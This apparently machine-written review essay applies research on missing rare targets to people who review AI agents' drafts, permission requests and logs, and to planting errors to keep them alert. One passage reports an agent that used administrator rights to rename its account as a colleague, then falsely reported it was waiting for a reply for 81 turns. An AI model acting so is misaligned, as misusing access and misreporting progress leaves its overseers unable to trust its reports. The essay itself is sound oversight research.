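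Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that when blue dots became rare, people became stricter about what they called blue if they got feedback and looser if they didn't. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. Half of the first 200 dots were blue, and after that only 10% were. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

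They explain this by what people can keep track of. People always have some idea of how often they say "yes". When targets become rare, people notice that they are saying it less and may suspect that they have become too strict, so they start saying it more readily. With feedback, they can also keep track of their mistakes. When targets are rare, there are few to miss, so a larger share of the mistakes are false alarms, and people say "yes" less often to avoid them.

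A second experiment, with spiky and rounded shapes instead of colours, gave the same result, except that people who did the session with feedback first stayed strict in the session without it. What people learn from feedback about how rare targets are can therefore persist after the feedback stops.

Concept change occurs only when the category has unclear boundaries. A $500 refund on a $50 order is an error no matter how rare such errors are, but whether a reply is too curt depends on what the reviewer considers curt. In most searches, people look for something better defined, and withholding feedback then usually shrinks or eliminates the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

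### False feedback

If people become less willing to report a target because they learn from feedback that targets are rare, feedback suggesting that they are missing targets should make them more willing. Schwark and colleagues (2012) tested this in a letter-search task by falsely telling participants that they had missed a target on 20% of the trials without one. Participants then missed fewer real targets and raised more false alarms. They were also earning and losing points, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

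Kunar and colleagues removed the points. Sixty volunteers without medical training, 20 in each of three groups, searched 500 mammograms, of which 4% contained a cancer. One group received no feedback on its performance. After each block of trials, the researchers told the other two groups that most people miss 20% of cancers and gave them an invented figure for their own misses, which averaged 16.5% for one group and 40% for the other.

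The people who thought they were missing 40% of cancers missed fewer than those who had been told nothing, but they also raised more false alarms. Their criterion had shifted without any change in their sensitivity. Flattering feedback made no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people false figures for both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both, but false alarms rose and misses did not fall.

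The feedback in these experiments came as a summary after a whole block of trials, as it usually does in work reviews. Caruso and colleagues found that such summaries had no effect on the size of the low-prevalence effect, but they had only six results, all from one publication. They suggest that the low-prevalence effect may come from implicit learning, which people do without noticing and which delayed feedback disrupts. That would help explain why warnings about rare targets achieve so little. A summary can still shift the criterion if its content is alarming enough, as it did for the volunteers who were told that they missed 40% of cancers.

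### Reviewers who seldom learn what they missed

Reviewers of an agent's drafts rarely get feedback after each decision, so the effect might be smaller in a review queue than in many experiments. It might even reverse for errors that are a matter of judgement.

One reason not to rely on this is that people can learn that targets are rare without any feedback. Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers, and mammographers know from long experience that few women screened have cancer. A reviewer can learn the same thing from the agent's published error rate, or from a month of approving nearly everything. People may miss rare targets because they believe targets are rare, and trial-by-trial feedback may only be the quickest way to acquire that belief. This would reconcile most of the results, though none of these experiments tested it directly.

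The feedback reviewers do get is also lopsided. When a reviewer rejects a good draft, a colleague who looks into it will soon find nothing wrong and may say so, but a complaint about a bad draft the reviewer approved may arrive weeks later and go to somebody else. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, people who hear mostly about their false alarms will try to raise fewer. This would push reviewers towards a stricter criterion for flagging errors, but the experiments described here can't show how strongly, because they gave feedback on both kinds of mistake or exaggerated the misses.

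Accurate feedback on missed errors could counter that pressure without anyone having to lie, but someone would have to collect it by checking approved drafts again or planting errors.

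## How far the effect applies to people checking AI agents

The effect applies only where errors are rare, and many agents still make them often. The customer-support agent mentioned earlier made errors in 12% of its consultations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two enterprise systems in which people had to review 30% and 39% of cases to bring reliability up to 76%. It also cites a test in which coding agents skipped files they should have reviewed in 68% of runs. Errors become rare when an agent does routine work it has mastered, or when automatic tests stop most bad drafts before a person sees them.

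Most of the evidence on the effect of rarity comes from people looking at pictures, so how far it applies to people checking AI agents depends on how much reading a draft resembles searching an X-ray.

### Pictures and drafts

The table compares a typical laboratory search with reviewing a queue of an agent's work. The last column shows whether each difference should strengthen or weaken the low-prevalence effect, judging by the effect's causes.

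| | Laboratory search | Agent queue | The effect should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Seconds | Minutes | Weaker |
| Amount to inspect | One picture | A draft, records, policies, perhaps a long log | Stronger |
| Kinds of target | One or a few familiar ones | Many, some of them new | Stronger |
| Feedback | Often after every answer | Seldom, and late | Weaker |
| Cost of a miss | None, or a few points | Real harm, usually to somebody else | Weaker, if the reviewer cares |
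| Source of the items | Chance | One agent with a track record | Stronger |

Having minutes instead of seconds to respond should prevent most accidental button presses. It doesn't guarantee a complete search, because reviewers have much more to look at. At 10% prevalence, Peltier and Becker's volunteers inspected only about 7 of 24 letters, and the log of a single agent run can have hundreds of entries.

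*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a log with 201 entries. The agent worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It used its administrator rights to rename its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only the last few entries would conclude that a colleague was slow to answer.

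The same study used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. In half of them, the error occurred within roughly the first fifth of the run. In 72%, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. So a reviewer who reads far enough back can often find the problem, but people stop reading sooner when errors are rare.

The variety of errors should make reviewers miss even more of them. If an agent errs in 0.2% of drafts and its errors divide evenly into ten kinds, each kind turns up once in 5,000 drafts. A reviewer who checks 200 drafts a day would see a given kind about once every five weeks. Players of the airport phone game missed most of the rarest items.

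Some errors also leave nothing on the screen to notice. AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient, often leave something out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors. They tested eight designs for an AI checker by giving each one a correct note and a faulty version of it. The checkers scored the faulty version lower 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

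People may not share AI checkers' difficulty with catching omissions. Fox and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. But where an AI checker chooses which items people see, they may never see the ones with omissions.

### Harder errors as well as rarer ones

In a laboratory, researchers can make targets rarer without making them harder to recognise. But an AI agent that improves will probably stop making obvious mistakes first, so its remaining errors will be harder for people to spot as well as rarer.

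In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The topics included general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The model got 69% of the questions right, and the majority answer from people was right 50% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which is fewer than three in ten of those the model got wrong.

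The participants were not experts, and they answered from scratch, which is often harder than checking an answer against a source. However, help from the model did little to help them catch its mistakes. When people saw the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about, their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by five points where it was wrong, and the five-point rise could be chance.

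If an agent's remaining errors get harder to spot as they get rarer, reviewers' sensitivity will fall along with prevalence. The miss rate could then rise by more than the 20 percentage points typical of laboratory studies. But only part of that rise would come from rarity, and making errors more frequent would not reduce the part caused by difficulty.

### Watching reliable automation

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how a machine's good record affects the people who supervise it, often with simulated cockpits. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people monitor an automated system during four 30-minute sessions while they did other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system detected fewer failures than people with the variable one. When monitoring was the only task, people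 detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied.

Because competing tasks affect this kind of complacency, it will probably vary between jobs. A full-time reviewer at a support desk has one task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who use an agent for their own work have to pursue a goal, answer the agent's requests and judge its actions at the same time. With several tasks at once, they are more like the volunteers in the cockpit.

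Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied failures as rare as those of a very good agent. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and watched several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants noticed a single failure of the automation over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. As the system became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. They also monitored it less well as they gained experience and when the displays were more demanding.

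The rarity of errors could explain these results, but so could trust in the agent and the vigilance decrement. It may be possible to predict how review will suffer as an agent improves without separating these causes. Choosing a remedy does require separating them, because planted errors would make errors more frequent but would not necessarily change what a reviewer thinks of the agent.

A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions don't prevent it and that it affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that in a survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34% named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, making it the most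 common answer.

### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

Researchers have also tested people on AI output, though with errors that were far from rare. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 messages from fictitious patients, with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained errors.

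On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

No real patient was at risk, so some physicians may have taken less care than they would at work. Still, their miss rate of 67% is far above the 30% for mammographers, who were looking for cancers present in about 1% of cases. More than one draft in five contained an error, so rarity is very unlikely to be the main reason the physicians missed so many. Errors may be hard to notice in a fluent reply that is mostly right, and editing a draft is a different task from searching it for errors.

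### Programmers and coding agents

*Looks Fine to Me* examines more closely how people miss such errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, people fixed 28 and missed 43 (61%).

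One task was to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who tested the code with a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance other than zero. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not have revealed the error.

Most people did check. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the compulsory checks. The 43 misses break down as follows:

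| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| The person never produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 34 |
| The person produced the evidence but did not realise what it meant | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In terms of Wolfe and Van Wert's model of search, most of these people stopped too soon or looked in the wrong place, and few saw the target and dismissed it. Being more willing to report errors would therefore have prevented few of these misses, unless it also changed how they searched.

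People rarely knew that they had missed a silent defect. On 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

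After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. This suggests that accurate feedback on missed errors may help, though practice could explain some of the improvement. One participant recalled suspecting "a trap in the questions". Participants' confidence hardly changed.

Seeing the agent fail may have a similar but brief effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If larger studies confirm it, coming across an error once a week will not keep a reviewer alert for long.

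Neither this experiment nor the one with physicians varied how often the AI erred, and in both it erred far more than 1% of the time. Two-thirds of the programming tasks contained a defect. Any estimate of what rarity would add has to rely on image searches. In three of those, people's criterion rose by about 0.75 when the prevalence of targets fell from 50% to between 2% and 10%. If the programmers' criterion rose by as much and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would miss about 85% of silent defects instead of 61%. This estimate is crude, particularly because most of their misses had little to do with the criterion. But it suggests that review might give little protection if rarity were added to the other difficulties.

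### Permission requests

Some agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request may take only seconds to review, and the answer is nearly always "yes", so this work resembles a laboratory search more than reading a draft does. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people facing repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite research on experienced developers who save effort by trusting that an agent will do what its plan says, or by assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

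A high approval rate can't show whether people are paying attention, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything a good agent requests. Review time might reveal more, as it did for the programmers, especially if people spend no longer on dangerous commands than on harmless ones.

### How long a reviewer ought to look

Spending less time on a better agent's work can also be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should check each draft to minimise the total time that checking and errors cost. Suppose a share q of drafts contain an error and it takes κ minutes on average to find one that is there. The chance of finding it within V minutes is

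1 − e^(−V/κ).

This assumes the reviewer searches steadily and has no idea where the error might be. After κ minutes they have a 63% chance of having found it, and after 2κ minutes an 86% chance, so each extra minute helps less than the one before.

Now suppose that an error takes R minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and costs D minutes of work later if the reviewer does not. (Lijo writes c for this cost, but here c already stands for the criterion.) The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is

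V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + q e^(−V/κ) D.

The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work. Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives

e^(−V/κ) = κ / [q(D − R)].

Lijo writes q† for κ/(D − R). The best checking time is then

V = κ ln(q/q†)

as long as q is greater than q†. At or below q†, the best checking time is zero, because even the first minute costs more than it saves.

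The left-hand side of the stopping equation, e^(−V/κ), is also the chance of missing an error that is there. So the miss rate of an ideal reviewer is q†/q, which rises as errors become rarer. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to fix and 600 to put right if it escapes, so q† is about 0.85%. That gives the following results:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors missed | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
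|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.2% | None | 100% | 2 |

The miss rate rises tenfold from the first row to the fourth, even though the reviewer behaves ideally in every row. Until the error rate falls to q†, a better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of errors the reviewer misses.

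If an escaped error does as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes of work, or about four working weeks, q† falls to 0.05%. The reviewer should then spend about seven minutes on each draft even when only 0.2% of drafts contain an error, and would miss a quarter of the errors. By the same reasoning, if an agent rarely errs on delivery questions but often errs on unusual refunds, reviewers should spend most of their time on the refunds.

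The formula assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, that every repair works, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to spend. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error, the number of escaped errors is no longer exactly constant. The logarithmic rule also fails for some other detection curves. But Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a reviewer who believes the agent errs less often will never spend longer checking than one who believes it errs more often, and will usually spend less time.

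A more practical problem is that reviewers seldom bear the consequences of errors they miss. Someone who has to clear 200 drafts a day may gain by checking quickly, even if wrong refunds cost the shop or the customer money and the employer needs far more thorough checking. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, who encountered a similar concern in the survey of banks, told American Banker that people with an incentive to speed through a process will probably defer to the AI.

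The reviewer also has to know the error rate. Lijo calculates what happens when someone believes an agent's error rate is a tenth of its true value. In the example, if the true rate is above 8.5%, this person saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but lets through ten times as many errors. When the harm from those errors is also counted in minutes, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft compared with believing the right rate. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only seven minutes per draft.

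Lijo tested some of these predictions with AI reviewers, not people. The reviewers checked AI-drafted briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When they knew the true error rate, they checked more figures as it rose, although they tended to check either everything or almost nothing. When Lijo told them that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewers checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none.

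The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* showed signs of both saving effort sensibly and trusting the code too much. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. But most of those who missed a silent defect were confident that their code met the requirements, whereas people who knowingly skip a check should be unsure of the result.

Measuring an agent's true error rate takes many careful audits. To be 95% confident that an agent errs in no more than 0.85% of drafts, someone has to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At the higher stakes, where q† is 0.05%, the number is about 6,000. A reviewer's ordinary approvals can't replace these audits, because they include any errors the reviewer missed.

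## What planted targets do to the detection of real ones

Planted errors can measure how well reviewers do without helping them catch more real errors. Many employers, for example, send staff simulated phishing emails and record who clicks the links. If fewer people click each month, staff may have become warier of suspicious emails in general, or they may have learned to recognize the simulations. To find out which, the employer would have to count how many people fall for real attacks.

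If reviewers catch more planted errors over time, they may only have learned to spot planted ones. The useful experiments planted extra targets but scored people on the targets that would have been there anyway.

### Artificial signals for sonar operators

Sonar operators watch a display for weak or brief signals. Targets are very rare, and operators usually get no feedback, so someone who misses a target may never find out. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) added artificial signals and told people how well they were doing. In four experiments, people detected targets markedly faster with this treatment, and the advantage generally grew the longer they had been on watch. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefit with trained sonar operators and prototype displays of an advanced sonar system.

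People also spent more time looking at the search display. They needed less evidence before reporting a target, and they became better at telling targets from noise. False alarms rose modestly, but people quickly recognised most of them and said so. Mackie and colleagues judged the increase acceptable in exchange for faster detection.

They also found that the benefit did not come simply from having more signals to find. Feedback was the other half of the treatment, so it presumably contributed. The results may not carry over fully to a review queue, where speed matters less. Because the advantage grew during the watch, the treatment may have mainly reduced the vigilance decrement rather than the effect of rarity.

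### Bursts of common targets

The only one of Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 remedies that worked dealt with rarity more directly, by adding bursts of searches in which targets were common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the procedure. People first practised on 300 simulated luggage X-rays, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 X-rays without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a target. Ten blocks of 40 extra X-rays interrupted this search. Half of these extras contained a target, and people were told after each answer whether they were right.

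The extra blocks raised the share of X-rays containing a target from 2% to about 16% (220 of 1,400). People then missed no larger a share of the targets in the 2% stretches than in the 50% blocks. But they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. The method also required 400 extra X-rays, while the 1,000 ordinary ones contained only 20 targets, so people searched 20 extra X-rays for each rare target they had a chance to find.

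Two later studies used bursts with professionals, one with cytologists in 2011 and one with newly trained airport screeners in 2013. As in 2007, people became more willing to report a target, both during the bursts and in the stretches that followed. Their sensitivity also rose, which had not happened in 2007.

Chen and Howe suggest that bursts can restore sensitivity only where rarity has reduced it. Rarity had reduced sensitivity for the cytologists and screeners, but not in the 2007 experiment. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues is compatible with this explanation. Although they found no consistent effect of rarity on sensitivity, they calculate that a new study could plausibly find anything from a gain of 0.7 standard deviations to a loss of 0.9.

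Bursts may also need to be repeated often. Chen and Howe cite evidence that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen trials, which a reviewer with 200 drafts a day would get through in an hour or two. However, *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with pictures of skin lesions, reports that prevalence and feedback have lasting effects on later decisions.

Chen and Howe also say that mixing a common target into the search for a rare one partly worked, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* counts this method among the failures of 2007. People found a rare tool more often when another kind of tool was common, but they did not find more guns when 44% of the images contained a water bottle. This suggests that planted targets have to resemble the real ones.

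### Probes scattered through the search

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with university students to test how closely planted targets have to resemble real ones. They scattered the planted targets through the search, as someone seeding a review queue would, instead of grouping them in bursts. They scored only the ordinary trials.

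In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly distorted Ls, with 12 letters in each display. Each student searched 250 displays without feedback, 10% of which contained a T, and did the same again with 50 extra displays added. For about half of the students, the extra displays formed a single block, and 50% contained a T. For the others, all 50 contained a T and appeared at random points. After a student answered an extra display that contained a T, a red circle appeared around the letter for three seconds, with a message to take a moment to look.

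Both versions raised the catch rate for ordinary targets, and neither was reliably better. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. Students also took longer to correctly answer that there was no target (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76), which suggests that they gave up less quickly.

#### Targets that the probes left out

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for two targets at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then added 50 probes to 150 ordinary displays and varied how many of the probes contained each letter. In the table of results, the middle column counts ordinary displays and probes together, and the last column gives the average rise in the catch rate for ordinary targets, divided by the standard deviation of that rise across students.

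| Share of probes containing the letter | Seen prevalence of the letter | Rise in catch rate (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the probes. They found it slightly less often, which could be chance, but the probes had also made that letter rarer by adding 50 displays without it. Like the students who saw both letters in the probes, these students took longer to answer that there was no target, but the extra search time did not help them find the missing letter.

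This is the most worrying result of the four experiments for a review queue. If an organisation plants only wrong refund amounts, its reviewers may catch more real refund errors but no more of the replies about the wrong merchant. Judged by the planted errors, review would seem to have improved, even though reviewers missed other kinds of error as often as before.

#### Where people looked

The third experiment used an eye tracker to find out what the probes had changed. Thirty-two students searched displays of 24 letters. One of the two targets appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. The students found 68.0% of ordinary targets without probes and 75.6% with them.

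Most of the improvement came from targets that students would otherwise never have looked at. In displays that had a target, students failed to look at it 17.8% of the time without probes and 12.5% of the time with them. Probes did not reliably reduce how often students looked at a target without recognising it. A reduction would be expected if probes had made students accept weaker evidence. Students searched about as much of the display either way, looking at 16.5 letters without probes and 16.8 with them before correctly answering that there was no target.

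Students looked at things in a different order. When most probes contained an O, for example, they looked at the Qs more often than at the Ls for about the first 12 fixations. People who usually stop before they have seen everything will find more targets if they start in the right places.

#### Whether feedback matters

In the fourth experiment, 81 students did the same task with 12 letters, again with an 80/20 split. Some got feedback on the probes. For the others, the probes looked exactly like ordinary displays, as planted errors would if nobody revealed them.

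| Target | Caught without probes | Caught with probes |
|---|---|---|
| In 80% of probes | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| In 20% of probes | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Students' detection rate for the often-probed target rose by 8.4 percentage points, so they missed 28% fewer of these targets than before. The three-point rise for the other target could be due to chance.

Students who got no feedback still caught more of the often-probed targets. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because students without it missed about 30% of the probes, and a probe that nobody notices can't make targets seem common. Students who got feedback also caught more of the seldom-probed targets, though this result only just reached significance on a one-sided test.

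Students in the feedback group caught 75.1% of targets overall, compared with 68.0% in the other group, and the researchers suggest that feedback improved motivation. But these averages include the stretch without probes, when nobody got feedback, and the difference between the groups was not reliably larger with probes. The feedback group may have been better at the task to begin with.

#### Limits of the probe experiments

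False alarms were so rare in these experiments that the researchers could not calculate sensitivity or the criterion in the usual way. They think probes may raise sensitivity, since students caught more targets without raising more false alarms. However, a small rise in false alarms would be hard to detect when nearly everyone raises almost none. An increase might become visible in a harder task, where clean items can look suspicious. When Chen and Howe planted targets in simulated mammograms with fuzzy tumours, catches and false alarms both rose.

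The researchers also chose letters that have no features in common, to make any effect on attention easy to see. Real errors share more features. The 2007 bursts used different pictures of guns and knives from those in the ordinary stretches and still worked, so a planted target doesn't have to be an exact copy of a real one. Becker and colleagues think a varied set of planted guns, knives and bombs might help people find weapons in general, but nobody has yet shown this. It is even less certain that categories like "refund errors" or "things the agent made up" would work in the same way.

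### A contest to label blood cells

On the app DiagnosUs, people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical and scientific images. The app checks their work by mixing images with known answers into the unlabelled ones. Epping, Caplin and colleagues used this system for a field experiment with 290 people, reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). Two of the six researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.

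Contestants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, called blasts. Two-thirds of the pictures were ordinary ones, 20% of which showed blasts, and contestants got no feedback on them. The other third had known answers, and contestants learned after each one whether they had been right. Blasts appeared in 20% of the known-answer pictures for about half of the contestants and in 50% for the rest. The higher rate raised the prevalence of blasts across all the pictures from 20% to 30%, while prevalence among the ordinary pictures stayed at 20%.

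When 20% of both the ordinary and the known-answer pictures showed blasts, contestants missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the ordinary pictures and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the healthy cells. When half of the known-answer pictures showed blasts, contestants missed fewer blasts in the ordinary pictures but raised more false alarms, as expected if they were using a looser criterion for calling a cell a blast.

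The experiment randomly assigned people to groups on a working platform, but it can't show how planting compares with no planting, because everyone saw known-answer pictures. It compares only two mixes of planted items. A second limit is that the real prevalence was 20%, which is 100 times the 0.2% error rate of a very good agent.

The prizes might also explain the result. A contestant's rank depended only on the known-answer pictures, so anyone who wanted to win had good reason to judge every picture as if half of them showed blasts, even after working out that most showed healthy cells. An employer who rated reviewers only on planted errors would create the same incentive, which might be useful if the reviewers had been too reluctant to object.

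#### Correcting answers afterwards

Known answers can also improve detection without changing how anybody searches. Some contestants used a slider to give the probability that a cell was a blast. The researchers averaged nine people's answers for each picture and found that the averages were far too low. When the average probability was between about 29% and 43%, roughly 75% of the cells were in fact blasts. (They had already adjusted each person's answers individually, which had made this bias worse.)

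They then corrected the averages with the formula

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β,

where p is the average and f(p) the corrected probability. The known-answer pictures supply the values of α and β. A positive β raises every estimate, and α controls how far the estimates spread out. If α were 1, for example, a β of 1.7 would turn 36% into 75%.

In the group that saw few blasts among the known-answer pictures, the corrected averages missed only about 9% of real blasts, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Simple majority votes of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%. The gain is large but depends on having many opinions about each item. When the researchers corrected each person's answers separately, individuals missed almost 60% of the blasts, so a support desk with one reviewer per draft could not expect much from this method.

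#### When majority votes make things worse

Having several people check each item and going with the majority can miss more targets than having one person check. Epping and colleagues show this using data from an earlier laboratory experiment with 57 students. In one condition, 10% of the cells were blasts. The students were told this and got no feedback during the main task. Individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and majority decisions by groups of seven missed an even larger share.

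The reason is simple arithmetic. If each of three people independently has a probability p of catching a target, the probability that at least two of them catch it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A majority vote of three reviewers misses more targets than a single reviewer does if individuals miss more than half of them, and fewer if individuals miss less than half. If individuals miss 30% of targets, the majority misses 22%. If they miss 61%, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did with silent defects, the majority misses 66%. Rejecting a draft whenever any reviewer objects would avoid this problem, but then a false alarm from one reviewer would be enough to reject a draft.

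The students' high miss rate also supports the idea that believing targets are rare is enough to cause misses, since no feedback during the main task taught them that blasts were rare.

### How many planted targets it takes

Every experiment in which planted targets improved detection used a great many of them. The table compares how many targets those experiments planted with how many Evans and colleagues did when they planted old cancer cases among real mammograms. The last column is the seed ratio as a percentage.

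| Experiment | Real prevalence | Seen prevalence | Planted targets per 100 real items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) | 2% | 16% | 20 |
| Probes, one letter (Becker and colleagues) | 10% | 25% | 20 |
| Probes, two letters (Becker and colleagues) | 20% | 40% | 33 |
| Blood cells, half of known answers positive (Epping and colleagues) | 20% | 30% | 25 |
| Mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 0.3% | 1% | Under 1 |

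Evans and colleagues thought they had planted too few cases to influence the prevalence effect. This suited them, because they wanted to measure how many cancers radiologists missed without changing that number. An organisation that only wants to measure its reviewers' performance can also plant just a few errors, but it should not expect the reviewers to catch more real errors as a result.

Adding ten seeds a day to 200 real drafts would raise the prevalence reviewers see from 0.2% to about 5%. That is five seeds per 100 real drafts, a rate between that of the mammogram study and those of the others. How much this would help depends on how the criterion responds when prevalence is very low. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the criterion shifted by about half a standard deviation for every ten percentage points of prevalence, so a rise of five points would shift it by only about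 a quarter of a standard deviation. In the airport phone game, however, detection improved by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in frequency. Going from 0.2% to 5% is a 25-fold increase, so if reviewers followed that pattern, the same ten seeds could help a great deal.

The phone game is probably the better guide because it included targets this rare, whereas the studies in the meta-analysis compared prevalence levels at least 25 percentage points apart. But the game had no planted targets. An experiment with real targets in fewer than 1% of items and a few planted targets per 100 items would settle the question, though it would need tens of thousands of items to include enough real targets.

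### A looser criterion, guided attention or more effort

Planted targets might make people more willing to report something, which in a review queue should help them catch every kind of error but also produce more false alarms. They might instead direct people's attention to the right places, which need not add false alarms but should help only with errors that resemble the planted ones. Or they might make people try harder, which should help with every kind of error, with the extra time as the main drawback.

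Of the effects of planted targets, a looser criterion has been found in the widest range of groups. Sonar operators, luggage searchers, cytologists, airport screeners and the blood-cell contestants all either adopted one or showed the rise in catches and false alarms that it produces. The shift does not seem to require deception. Chen and Howe told their volunteers that they had added fake targets to raise the prevalence, and the criterion still shifted.

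The formula for the ideal criterion gives a rough estimate of the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5 treats the two as equally bad and sets the criterion to suit the prevalence they see. At a prevalence of 0.2%, this reviewer misses 89% of errors and wrongly reports almost no clean drafts. If seeds raise the prevalence they see to 5%, the reviewer misses 47% of errors and wrongly reports 0.75% of clean drafts. In a week with 1,000 real drafts, two of them faulty, the reviewer would catch about 0.8 more real errors with the seeds than without them, and raise about seven more false alarms.

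That is about nine false alarms for each extra error caught, which is worthwhile if a missed error does more harm than nine false alarms. But the gain comes from making reviewers think the agent errs more often than it does. An employer could in principle get the same result by persuading reviewers to object more readily, although warnings and instructions have a poor record of achieving this.

There is less evidence for guided attention, and all of it comes from one laboratory's studies of searches for letters, but the eye-tracking evidence is unusually direct. Guided attention may also matter more for long records than for simple pictures. Most of the programmers who missed a defect in *Looks Fine to Me* never produced the evidence of it, and planted errors that taught them to test refunds might have led them to it. But a reviewer who has learned to check refunds first may stop before checking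 anything else.

The evidence that planted targets help by motivating people is weaker. The sonar operators' extra time at the display is consistent with this explanation, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards improve the detection of rare targets, although prevalence had a stronger influence. Becker and colleagues also mention that airport screeners found threat image projection made their work more engaging. None of these findings shows that planted targets improve detection because people try harder.

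In *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, Diaz and Hancock (2025) tried to separate the motivating effect of feedback from the effect of the information it contains. Students watched two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and pressed a key when the digits were equal or differed by one, which happened about twice a minute. One group saw a happy face after a correct detection and an angry face after a mistake. Another group saw the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" and their response time. Of three other groups, one saw a neutral face, one saw the word "Saved" and one saw nothing.

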